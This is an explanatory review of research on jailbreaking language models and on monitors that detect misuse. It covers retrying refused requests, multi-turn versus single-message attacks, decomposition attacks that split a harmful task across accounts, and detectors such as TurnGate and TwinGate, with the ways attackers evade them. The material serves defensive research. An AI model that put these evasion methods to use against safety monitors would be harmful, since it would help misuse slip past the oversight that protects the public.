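An image classifier normally gives the same picture the same label every time, so repeating a failed query is pointless. A language model generates its words partly at random, so a request it refuses once may succeed when repeated unchanged.

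Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, another 2023 model, 100 times each in their original wording, at the default temperature of a common program for running models. None had succeeded in the single-reply test. With 100 replies, a judge that checked for specific and convincing answers found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and the researchers put the figure at 42% after reading the replies informally. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases gave a figure of 100%, partly because it counted incoherent replies as successes.

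If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Applying this to an average success rate exaggerates the effect of retries, because some requests are much harder than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, therefore let p vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the attack success rate is then approximately

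1 − C × N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small α means that many requests have a success probability close to zero, so extra attempts help more slowly.

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values the researchers used in a simulation, attempts succeed 9.1% of the time on average. The table compares this case with one in which every request has a 9.1% chance of succeeding.

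| Attempts per request | All requests equally hard | Difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89% |

The researchers used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1 mini did better than another with a single attempt but had fallen behind by 15 attempts. Testers who try each request only once can therefore misjudge which attack is more dangerous.

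### Turns or extra attempts

A five-turn conversation gives the attacker five replies, any of which might be harmful. Researchers disagree about whether multi-turn attacks succeed because of how the conversation develops or mostly because they provide more attempts.

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 86% over five turns and 35% for a single turn, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and adaptation. But five independent single-turn attempts, each with a 35% chance, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real attempts on the same request would do somewhat worse, because some requests are harder than others. Without a test of five separate single-turn attempts per request, the gap between 35% and 86% is weak evidence that conversation helps the attack.

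*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 10,389 prewritten conversations. The conversations' advantage over single messages grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single messages did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

This comparison favours the conversations in several ways. Song and colleagues kept conversations that had already succeeded against a group of test models, while another attack method wrote the single messages. Choosing the categories where single messages did worst also makes a large improvement more likely. In the same paper, retries alone had an effect of similar size. On a small DeepSeek model, ten attempts instead of one raised the benchmark's success rate from 26.6% to 77.9%, according to one judge. The judges are another source of doubt. On that model, this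 judge agreed with human reviewers only 13.4% of the time, and the other judge flagged 60% of the harmless replies.

The way researchers score a conversation can also make extra turns appear to help the attacker. Some count an attack as successful only if the final reply is harmful, and others if any reply is. *SEMA-Auto* reports both measures, averaged here over five models.

| Method | Final reply only | Any reply |
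|---|---|---|
| GOAT | 17.6% | 63.0% |
| FITD | 31.7% | 42.4% |
| Crescendo | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| X-Teaming | 52.2% | 60.1% |
| SEMA-Auto | 82.2% | 88.8% |

GOAT was the weakest of seven earlier interactive methods by the first measure and the second best by the other. Counting any reply is a reasonable way to measure danger, because a real attacker can keep a harmful answer from the middle of a conversation. But it is an unfair way to compare a conversation with a single message that gets only one reply. More replies also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of harmless replies as harmful and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly mark at least one reply in about 40% of conversations with ten harmless replies.

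The closest comparison comes from *David vs. Goliath* (2026), in which a trained attacker tries to make another AI agent misuse its tools. One version of the attacker could use three turns, and the other had a single turn with room for a longer message. On the hardest tasks, the three-turn version's success rate peaked at 77.4% and the single-turn version's at 73.1%, so the extra turns added about four points in this setting. The single-turn version didn't use the extra room, and its messages ended up about as short as the three-turn version's.

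*APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of attempts to make AI agents approve payments, also found little general benefit from multi-turn attacks. In the forged-receipt category, 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts succeeded, compared with 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts. In the other categories combined, 18 of 34,253 multi-turn attempts succeeded, compared with 9 of 36,020 single-turn attempts. Nearly all of the gain came from one technique, so an overall average would overstate how much conversation helps attackers in general.

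Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, took conversations in which people had successfully attacked language models and condensed each into a single message. These messages succeeded 70.6% to 95.9% of the time, depending on the model, and beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. The combined score uses the best of three condensed versions, so some of the advantage may come from having three attempts. The single messages also contained everything people had worked out in the original conversations. The results suggest that an attacker who already has the content can often skip the conversation, but they don't show that the attacker could have found the content without it.

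Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) make the same distinction in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*. They took conversations in which the attack had succeeded, removed the earliest messages and sent the rest to the model in a new conversation. On average, about half of the messages were enough for the attack to succeed again. For five-turn attacks by X-Teaming, the shortest sequence that still worked averaged 51% of the original length. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks worked with the last message alone.

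This method may underestimate how many messages an attack needs. Each shortened version gets new, partly random replies, so testing several gives the attack several chances to succeed by luck. Wei and colleagues also stress that the removed turns may have helped the attacker find the later ones.

They found that a long history can even hinder an attack. When failed X-Teaming attacks continued for five more turns with their full history, the success rate rose by an average of 8.8 points. When they continued from their most promising point with only the messages needed to reach it, the rate rose by 17.4 points. However, finding that shorter history takes extra calls to the model, so the two groups didn't have equal query budgets.

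Some evidence suggests that a conversation gives an attacker more than extra attempts. The 2026 survey of multi-turn jailbreaks found that how a conversation was arranged mattered more than its length or the number of queries. In *MT-JailBench*, replacing Crescendo's way of writing messages with those of other methods substantially lowered its success rate under the same limits. The two best methods in the strictest test both write each message in response to the conversation so far.

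On this evidence, extra attempts probably account for much of the advantage that papers attribute to multi-turn attacks, although a few techniques depend on earlier turns. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare single-message and multi-turn attacks using the same number of calls and the same requests, attacker, target and judge.

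## Monitors that connect requests to a language model

Image detectors such as Blacklight look for near-copies, but the requests in a decomposition attack need not resemble each other. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities, asking for cover letters and answers to interview questions. The two kinds of request have little wording in common, and many honest applicants make both. A stateful defense for language models therefore has to group requests by something other than wording.

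The simplest choices are the account and the conversation. A service that can't rely on either can try to group requests by purpose.

### A history for each account

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown and colleagues, first published in June 2025) assumes an attacker with two models, a weak one without safeguards that runs on the attacker's own computer and a strong commercial one that refuses harmful requests. In a decomposition attack, the weak model splits a harmful request into questions, the strong model answers them, and the weak model combines the answers. The defender can link everything a user sends to one account, even across sessions.

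Such an attack matters only if the strong model contributes something. Brown and colleagues call this contribution misuse uplift:

uplift = r_attack − r_weak

where r_attack is the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak model completes alone.

Existing tests could not measure uplift well. Weak models already scored highly on some of them, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a standard test of hazardous knowledge, so an attacker had almost no refusals to get around. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions in more harmful forms and filtered 4,800 candidates. They kept the 4,042 questions on which three strong models that rarely refuse agreed on the answer, then narrowed these to the 1,227 that Claude Sonnet refused. The final set has 50 biology questions that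 weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs. Because the researchers used agreement between models to decide which answers were correct, a mistake that all three models shared would count as the right answer.

Each attack could make twelve calls to the strong model per question. The table gives the share of biology questions answered correctly.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition attack |
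|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Decomposition had its largest advantage against GPT-5, which refused nearly all of the original questions but answered 48.3% of the harmless-looking ones. An ordinary jailbreak did as well as decomposition or better against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

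The strong model accounts for only part of these percentages, because the questions are multiple-choice and the weak model got about 30% of them right when it answered its own sub-questions. Uplift also depends on how good the attacker's own model is. With Qwen3-235B, a much larger model whose weights anyone can download, the attacker got 73% right both with and without GPT-5's help.

To measure how easily a defender could detect the attacks, the researchers mixed prompts derived from the refused questions with prompts derived from WMDP questions that models answer freely. They compared detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one (0.5 for guessing).

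| Detector | Judges | AUC on decomposition attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, a standard safety classifier | One prompt | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard trained on these attacks | One prompt | 0.76 |
| The same, with a buffer | One account | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B | One prompt | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-70B, with a buffer | One account | 0.86 |

On jailbreaks, Llama Guard scored 0.71 without the extra training and 0.89 with it, so decomposition was harder to detect in both cases.

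The buffer is meant to catch attackers who send harmless filler between their harmful prompts. If one prompt in 100 is harmful, a window of the latest 30 prompts contains a harmful one only 26% of the time. The buffer instead keeps the 30 prompts with the highest suspicion scores, however old they are. After each new prompt, a language model judges them together, and if it finds misuse, the service refuses the user's later requests.

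This works only if harmful prompts score higher than most harmless ones, but the attacker has written them to look harmless. Brown and colleagues report that filler still caused many more false alarms with every classifier they tried.

The paper's detailed results are hard to interpret. With one prompt in ten harmful, 84% of the prompt-level detector's flags were wrong when it caught 90% of the harmful prompts, so it must have flagged more than half of the harmless ones. With the buffer, 81% to 87% of flags were wrong, and this hardly changed even when only one prompt in 4,000 was harmful. But accounts in the main experiment had at most 400 prompts, so at that ratio more than 90% of attackers would have sent no harmful prompts. Unless this test used longer histories, the monitor can't have been reacting to harmful prompts. The paper also calls these percentages false positive rates, but they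 are shares of flags, not of harmless users.

The researchers did not test an attacker who switches accounts. They argue that creating new accounts takes money and effort, and that switching may itself look suspicious.

### Following one conversation

When the whole attack takes place in one conversation, a monitor needs no account history. In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a lightweight sequential monitor, which is a language model. After each new user message, it reads all of the user's messages so far and judges whether together they serve a harmful goal. It doesn't read the assistant's answers, so it can act before the assistant replies.

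Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, retested this approach. They used a language model to turn 582 harmful and 583 harmless series of requests from the 2025 work into full transcripts of an AI agent at work. A monitor with one of the original prompts caught 94.4% of the harmful transcripts at a false positive rate of at most 10%.

The monitor's timing was much worse. Pramod and colleagues defined a harm window that runs from the agent's first harmful step to the step that carries out the overall goal. Even at its best setting, the monitor raised its first flag inside this window in only 13.6% of harmful transcripts, and most of the other flags came too early. Another monitor read the whole transcript but judged only the agent's latest action. It caught about as many attacks and raised its first flag inside the window in 43.3% of them.

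An early flag still stops the attack, but a monitor that reacts to preparatory questions will also flag honest users who ask them for good reasons. With most of the underlying models, monitors that judged actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused to take what would have been its first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives, though a provider might well want to know about the attempt.

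The 2025 prompt detected prompt injection little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.51. In these attacks, the harmful instruction comes from an email or web page that the agent reads. All the transcripts were fixed in advance, and Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that good results on them are no evidence of how a monitor would perform against a deliberate adversary.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, argue that a monitor should read the assistant's answers too. The same questions can be safe if the assistant replies in general terms and dangerous if it supplies the missing details. Their monitor, TurnGate, reads the whole conversation and the answer the assistant is about to send, then either delivers the answer or replaces it with a refusal. The ideal moment to block is

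t* = the first turn at which the conversation, including the pending answer, contains enough information to achieve the harmful goal

In one example, an attacker asks how to secure cryptocurrency payments, then how to validate transactions, and finally how to build these features into a phishing site. TurnGate blocked the third answer, while a sequential monitor blocked the second.

To train TurnGate, the researchers ran an automated attack against a commercial model and recorded the turn at which the attack had gathered enough information. They collected 8,000 such conversations and 8,000 harmless ones on related subjects in chemistry and cybersecurity. Training rewarded a small language model for blocking at exactly that turn and penalised it for blocking too early, missing an attack or interrupting a harmless conversation.

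The table shows results on conversations held out from training. A monitor missed an attack if it had not blocked the conversation by turn t*.

| Monitor | False positive rate | Missed | Blocked early | Blocked at t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential monitor, Qwen3-4B | 10.2% | 83.1% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Sequential monitor, GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.2 reading the answers too | 17.4% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
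| TurnGate | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

The false positive rates are measured per conversation. The harmless conversations were all on sensitive subjects, so the rates should be lower for ordinary traffic. Still, TurnGate interrupted one in six of these harmless conversations.

The comparison doesn't show that reading the answers made the difference. GPT-5.2 missed far more attacks when it read them, although it blocked half as many harmless conversations. Training clearly mattered, because before the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, the same small model missed 37.9% of attacks at almost the same false positive rate. TurnGate's early blocks also came, on average, less than halfway to t*, so it often reacted well before the answer that would have completed the attack.

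TurnGate was less effective on subjects it hadn't been trained on. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity. When the cybersecurity version was tested on chemistry attacks, it missed 41.2%, compared with 11.8% for the chemistry version. Shen and colleagues call the loss moderate, but a provider would have to expect roughly two to four times as many misses on subjects missing from the training data.

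The researchers also tested TurnGate against an attacker who, when blocked, returns to an earlier point in the conversation and tries another route. The attacker succeeded on 26% of goals with five attempts and on nearly 68% with 25. This attacker used the same method that had produced the training data, and the researchers did not tune it against TurnGate. An attack designed to evade TurnGate might do better, as OARS did against the image detectors.

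A conversation monitor also can't connect questions that an attacker asks in separate conversations.

### Grouping by purpose

*TwinGate* describes a defense for a service that receives all users' requests in one mixed stream, with no usable account or session data. Like Blacklight, it compares each request with a shared store of earlier ones and blocks it if it matches even one. But *TwinGate* matches requests by purpose, whatever their wording.

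Ordinary text encoders place requests close together when their subjects are similar. A request for a script that goes through folders might be one step in writing ransomware, but nothing in its text connects it with the other steps. TwinGate's designers therefore trained an encoder to make that connection. The method is related to the contrastive training in the 2019 image detector, which pulled altered copies of a picture together. Here, training pulls together the pieces of one harmful goal. For a harmful request with encoding zᵢ, the loss is

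Lᵢ = −average of log [exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ)]

The average is over the other pieces p of the same goal, and the sum covers every other request j in the training batch. The product zᵢ·zₚ measures similarity and equals 1 for identical encodings, while τ sets how strongly differences count.

Suppose τ is 0.1 and the batch contains one other piece of the same goal and one harmless request. If their similarities to zᵢ are 0.2 and 0.6, the loss is about 4.0. If training raises the other piece's similarity to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.13. Lowering the harmless request's similarity to 0.2 then reduces the loss to almost zero.

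Harmless requests appear only in the sum, so training pushes them away from harmful ones without pulling them towards each other. When training also pulled harmless requests together, detection became much worse. The designers also included the complete harmful request in the training data, because two pieces that look unrelated are each easier to link to the full request than to each other. The test data contained only the pieces.

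At run time, TwinGate first uses an ordinary encoder to look for an earlier request with nearly the same literal meaning. If it finds one, it gives the new request the same decision. Otherwise, it uses the trained encoder to find the stored request with the most similar purpose, and blocks the new request if the similarity is above a threshold. Near-copies revealed attacks on image models, but TwinGate allows a near-copy if it allowed the earlier request. Many honest users ask the same questions, and without the first check the trained encoder would treat the repeats as parts of an attack.

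The first piece of an attack passes unless it matches something already in the store. In one test, the monitor made its first block at piece 2.65 on average, so an attacker usually received one or two answers before being blocked. Requiring two matches instead of one raised that average to 3.40 and reduced the share of attacks detected from 77% to 73%.

TwinGate's designers built a dataset of 3.62 million requests, including pieces of about 8,700 harmful goals, and tested the system on goals that were not in its training data. It detected more than 76% of attacks with a false positive rate below 0.2%. An attack counted as detected if TwinGate blocked at least one piece, so the attacker may still have succeeded in some of these cases. On a day with a million harmless requests and 100 attacks, TwinGate would wrongly block up to 2,000 requests and detect about 76 attacks at these rates.

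In the same test, a version of the sequential monitor had a false positive rate above 10%, nearly 100 times TwinGate's at the same detection rate. The comparison probably disadvantages the sequential monitor, since its designers meant it for one conversation, not a stream of unrelated requests.

TwinGate's encoders are small enough to check over 1,700 requests per second on four graphics processors. One processor's memory holds about six million stored requests and would fill up in about an hour at that speed. An attacker could wait until the service had deleted the earlier pieces of an attack, so TwinGate merges similar entries before it runs out of space. In a test that spaced the pieces of each attack as far apart as possible, detection held up well when the store could hold a quarter of the traffic but declined noticeably when it could hold only 15%.

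Unlike the 2025 conversation monitors in the retest, TwinGate was also tested against attackers who knew its design. An automated decomposition attack succeeded 99% of the time without a defense and 9% with TwinGate. Rewording every piece raised the 9% to 16%. Attackers reached 18% when they had a copy of the encoder's weights and optimised each piece to look unlike the blocked ones. Extra attempts hardly helped, because TwinGate stores failed requests, which makes later pieces of the same attack easier to match. With OARS, by contrast, each rejection helped the attacker find a better spacing. The designers also tried to poison the store so that TwinGate would block honest users, but the false positive rate stayed at about 0.2%.

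TwinGate's weak point is its matching rule, which blocks a request that matches an earlier one in purpose even if a different, honest person sent the earlier one. The original test included many harmless requests, but it didn't pair the attack pieces with honest requests for exactly the same thing.

Sun and colleagues, a team with the same first author, added such requests in August 2026. They used programming tasks and allowed a defense to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same functions and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. When TwinGate's thresholds were set to meet both limits, it blocked nothing and every attack succeeded. Settings that met only the first limit blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated requests. A monitor modelled on the 2025 sequential design met both limits on the main test set, but 97.6% of attacks succeeded.

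Some of TwinGate's failure may be specific to this test. The researchers used the published version without retraining it for programming tasks, and it truncated long requests. After they fixed the truncation, TwinGate's scores distinguished requests for the relevant functions from unrelated traffic with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC for distinguishing an attacker's request from an honest request for the same function was 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Those two requests differ only in what the sender will do with the answer, which can't be determined from the text.

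## What monitors cannot do when accounts cannot be linked

TwinGate could not distinguish an attacker's request from an honest request for the same function. Sun and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, any monitor that rarely blocks honest users must let most attacks through if the attacker uses accounts that the service cannot link.

An earlier paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), proved that limiting how much harmful information an attacker can piece together from harmless-looking answers also makes the model less useful to honest users. Its guarantee holds for an attacker with a fixed number of queries, so the service has to know which queries belong to that attacker. Sun and colleagues studied the case where the service doesn't know this.

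### Who receives the answers

In this model, a linkable group contains requests that the service can connect, for example by account or timing. An access coalition contains requests whose answers reach the same person or team. For an ordinary customer with one account, the two are the same. An attacker who spreads four requests over four unconnected accounts has four linkable groups but one coalition, and combines the answers outside the service's monitoring.

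Open-source software can already spread one person's queries across several accounts. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into interfaces for other software. Of the 1,588 routes it traced to the underlying services, 19.1% could select or rotate among several accounts. The reverse happens when such a project serves several people through one account, which makes them look like a single user to the service.

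Sun and colleagues gave their imaginary defender every advantage except knowledge of the coalitions. The defender sees all earlier requests from all users, knows which requests can be linked, and has unlimited computing power. It can also have a perfect map from each request to the function that request provides. Any limit on this defender therefore also applies to a real monitor that works from the same traffic.

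### Two worlds with the same traffic

Suppose a harmful program needs functions A, B and C, and three accounts each ask for a different one. The accounts could belong to a single attacker or to three programmers who have never met. The wording, accounts and times of the requests are identical in both cases.

A monitor receives the same input in both worlds, so it makes the same decisions. If it allows all three requests, the attack succeeds in the first world and nothing bad happens in the second. If it blocks one, it stops an attack in the first world and refuses an honest programmer in the second. Analyzing risk scores, draft answers or the model's internal activity can't help, because they all derive from the same requests. Only information from elsewhere, such as a verified identity, could distinguish the two worlds.

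The argument shows that both worlds are possible, but not that they are equally likely. If hardly anyone else asks for A, B or C, three such requests are good evidence of an attack. The harm done by acting on that evidence depends on how many honest users want the same functions.

### The price of withholding one function

Sun and colleagues measure this price in matched harmless requests. These ask for a function that an attacker also needs, but the answers go to honest users who don't combine them into anything harmful. If the attacker makes one attempt per function, then

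attack success rate ≥ 1 − B/D

where B is the average number of matched harmless requests that the defender blocks during an attack campaign, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every protected task with certainty.

Suppose a task needs three functions, which 10, 25 and 40 honest users also want. The defender needs to withhold only one function, so it chooses the first. It can't tell which of the 11 requests for that function is the attacker's, so it has to block all 11, including the ten honest ones. Stopping the attack half the time would mean blocking five honest requests on average. D is the number of honest users who want each task's least requested function, summed over all protected tasks.

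The best policy under this bound makes one random choice for the whole campaign. It either withholds the function of each task whose loss reduces usefulness least, or allows everything. Choosing randomly for each task separately would reduce usefulness by the same amount but would help an attacker who needs to complete only one task, whichever it is.

The simplest example in the paper has 91 tasks that need 365 functions in total, with one matched harmless request for each function. D is 91, one per task, so stopping every attack means blocking 91 of the 365 harmless requests, or 24.93%. If the defender may block only 1% of them, B is 3.65 and at least 96% of attacks succeed. If the limit is 10%, about 60% of attacks still succeed.

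The bound describes the task that the defender protects least. A defender who gives up on some tasks can do better on average. In the full dataset, stopping all 91 tasks also stops 17.54% of the matched harmless requests, but stopping only the quarter of tasks that affect the fewest harmless requests stops just 2.23% of them.

### Why familiar accounts help

The calculation so far assumes that the service cannot use accounts to distinguish honest requests from the attacker's. Suppose instead that all honest requests for a function come from one long-standing account, such as a company's, while the attacker uses new accounts. The service can then pick one function per task, block the first request for it from any new account, and allow requests from accounts it recognises.

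In the full dataset of 11,393 matched harmless requests, this rule stops every single-attempt attack and blocks about 0.80% of the harmless requests, or one per task. If each harmless request also comes from a new account, the rule has to block 17.54% of them, or about 22 per task. The requests are the same in both cases, but in the second, accounts can't be used to identify ordinary users.

Sun and colleagues also tried 800 random groupings between these extremes. When at most 1% of matched requests could be blocked, the median attack success rate was 80%, and the middle 90% of results ranged from 36% to 91%. The rule also depends on the attacker's accounts looking new, so an attacker with older accounts could remove much of the rule's advantage.

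### What changes when the attacker can retry

After a refusal, an attacker can reword the request or send it from another account. If each attempt to obtain function i passes with probability rᵢ, independently of the others, the chance of obtaining every function within R attempts each is

success = Π [1 − (1 − rᵢ)ᴿ], multiplied over all the needed functions

If a task needs four functions, each with a 50% chance of passing, an attacker with one attempt at each gets all four with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. With five attempts at each, the chance for each function rises to 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%, and the chance of getting all four rises to 88.1%.

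| Chance that one attempt passes | One attempt per function | Five attempts | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65.6% | 99.996% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 6.25% | 88.1% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 2.8% | 59.5% |

With more attempts, an attacker's chance of success approaches 100% unless the service always refuses at least one function the attack needs. If honest and hostile requests for that function can't be told apart, the service can guarantee this only by refusing the function to everyone. But the formula assumes that the service treats each attempt like the first, so it would overstate how much retrying helps against TwinGate.

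Honest users retry too, which makes the defense more expensive. Let β be the share of matched harmless requests that the service blocks, including repeats, and let d be D divided by the number of original requests. The lowest possible attack success rate is then

1 − β / (d × [R − (R − 1)β])

or zero if this is negative. In the favourable case with long-standing accounts, d is 0.80%. With β at 1%, the formula gives zero for one attempt, 37% for two and 92% for sixteen.

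The limit depends on how the service counts false blocks. If it counts each honest user once, however many times it refuses the same request, the limit becomes 1 − f/d, where f is the share of honest users who never get their answer. This limit does not depend on the number of attempts. In the favourable case, the provider could still stop every attack by leaving 0.80% of honest users without an answer.

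### Ten policies and 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues screened 491 synthetic programming tasks with an unauthorised purpose and ran the code only in a local sandbox. A task qualified if two commercial models refused it outright, the attacker's own model could not complete it alone, and the separately requested functions worked when combined. Of the 262 tasks that qualified, 91 had at least ten matched harmless requests for every function. Those 91 tasks need 365 functions, which the paper calls operations.

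Language models wrote the matched harmless requests by placing each function in an innocent setting. A request counted only if its answer passed the same automatic tests as the answer to the attacker's request. The researchers then rotated which request belonged to the attacker without changing anything visible to the monitors, so no monitor could succeed by recognising the attacker's style.

The researchers tested ten policies, including one with no defense and one with the perfect map from requests to functions. False blocks could not exceed 1% of matched harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic, the same limits that TwinGate had to meet. They chose each policy's settings on separate tasks, then tested it on 21 similar tasks and 23 from families that were new to every defense. The table shows seven of the policies, with one attempt per function.

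| Policy | Attack success, similar tasks | Matched harmless requests blocked | Attack success, new families | Matched harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Monitor with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
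| Monitor with descriptions of protected tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Matching requests to known functions | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Perfect map, all users together | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

The other three, including TwinGate, blocked nothing. No policy within both limits stopped more than 2.4% of attacks on either set of tasks. Badly chosen settings explain only a small part of this. Even when the researchers used the new families themselves to pick the best settings, attack success was 96.3% at the 1% limit and 60.3% at a 10% limit.

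Five of the eight scores the monitors used distinguished requests for these functions from unrelated traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99. But the monitors could not separate the attacker's requests from matched harmless ones. Across 1,381 settings tested on the new families, the median policy blocked the attacker's requests only 1.03 times as often as the harmless ones.

The same problem occurs with the perfect map, which makes no errors in reading the requests. When it combined all users' requests in one record, it stopped every attack but blocked more than a fifth of the matched harmless requests. When it kept a separate record for each linkable group, it blocked nothing, and every attack succeeded. A reference policy given information about who combined the answers stopped every attack without blocking any honest user.

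Retries removed most of the remaining protection. In an easier test, meant to check that the benchmark could detect a successful defense, two policies held attack success to 8.75% and 0% when the attacker had one attempt. With a second attempt, those rates rose to 98.75% and 98.88%. On the new families, where matched harmless requests were most plentiful, every policy within the limits let through at least 99.4% of attacks when the attacker had one attempt and all of them when the attacker had two.

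The researchers also simulated an attacker who learned which ways of presenting a request were most likely to pass by seeing only whether the service allowed or blocked each one, much as OARS saw only answers and rejections. The attacker used Thompson sampling, a standard method that tries each option in proportion to the chance that it is the best. Over 3,072 simulated settings, its median success rate was 99.4% with one attempt per function, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who always used the same presentation. An attacker who knew every probability in advance did only slightly better, at 99.8%. The simulated defenses did not change while the attacker learned, which made its task easier. A real service could update its defenses, but it could not tell from its own blocks whether it had stopped an attacker or an honest user.

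### How realistic the assumptions are

The theorem matters only if honest users want every function that the attacker needs. If no honest user wants one of them, the service can block it without affecting honest users. Language models wrote the matched harmless requests, so the experiment shows that harmless requests for these functions are possible, but not how often real users send them. The rotation also made the requests interchangeable by design, so the experiment can't show whether real attackers' requests are interchangeable.

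Some evidence suggests that attackers leave traces across accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, grouped similar requests from different accounts and passed suspicious groups to a language model. With 100 harmless conversations for every hostile one, this method caught 65.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% for a monitor that judged each conversation separately. But this test was much easier than Sun and colleagues' because the harmless traffic was ordinary coding and web use, with no honest requests matched to the attacker's.

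A flaw in the matched harmless requests makes some of the results in the table less reliable. These requests all begin with the same 162-character passage, followed by a long description of the background. Four monitors received only the first 400 characters of each request, which almost never included the part that asked for the function. These monitors also relied on a small language model (two billion parameters). With the added text removed, their scores no longer separated the original attack requests from the harmless ones, but this was a test of the scores, not a rerun of the whole experiment. The results for the perfect map are better evidence because they don't depend on how well a model reads.

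The 1% limit is also a choice. In one test, matched harmless requests made up only 0.061% of all harmless traffic. At that share, using the perfect map to stop every attack would block about 155 of every million harmless requests, which many providers might accept. Sun and colleagues object that this figure understates the harm, since about a quarter of the people who need those functions would still be refused. Matched requests would also make up a larger share of harmless traffic as the provider protected more tasks, and no provider has a perfect map.

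Programming tasks made automatic testing possible, but they are a narrow sample. The researchers kept only tasks whose pieces were known to fit together, so an attack against no defense succeeds 100% of the time. Of the tasks they screened, 53% met that standard. Attackers would probably fail more often than the table shows, especially in fields such as biology, where they can't check an answer by running it.

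Accounts, which are free in the theory, are cheap in some countries. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), verifying a fake account by text message cost an average of $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan. In the main retry test, which allowed up to five attempts per function, attacks used an average of 3.5 to 5.4 requests per task, depending on the defense, with each request sent from a new account. Those accounts would cost $0.90 to $1.41 per task at the US price and $17 to $27 at the Japanese price. To learn what passes, the attacker made 2,048 trial requests before the test on new families, which would cost about $530 at the US price if each needed its own account. These prices are averages over many kinds of platform and don't include payment cards or identity documents, which an AI service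 might also require.

It is also uncertain how hard accounts are to link in practice. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tried to match anonymous conversations to known users from the text alone. They identified at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 users of coding assistants, and for up to about 10% of chat users. Rewriting the text to hide its author made little difference. However, with the same settings, their method also wrongly matched up to 10% of users with no earlier history, so a service could not safely block people on this evidence. An attacker who sends a single machine-written request from each account would also give the service much less text to compare.

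Pham and colleagues also describe companies that sell anonymous access to language models by passing on customers' requests without identifying details. Honest people who use these services for privacy look like new, unconnected users, the case where Sun and colleagues found defense most burdensome.

### Evidence and costs that would restore a defense

Sun and colleagues suggest giving the service independent evidence about who receives the answers. The evidence could come from reliable links between accounts, reputation, payment records, or information about where an answer went and what happened when someone used it. Or the service could limit what people can do with the answers, for example by granting access only for an approved purpose, restricting tools, or keeping code inside a sandbox. These measures don't contradict the theorem, because they add information or restrictions that its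 model leaves out. They also make the service harder to use, and attackers may find ways around them.

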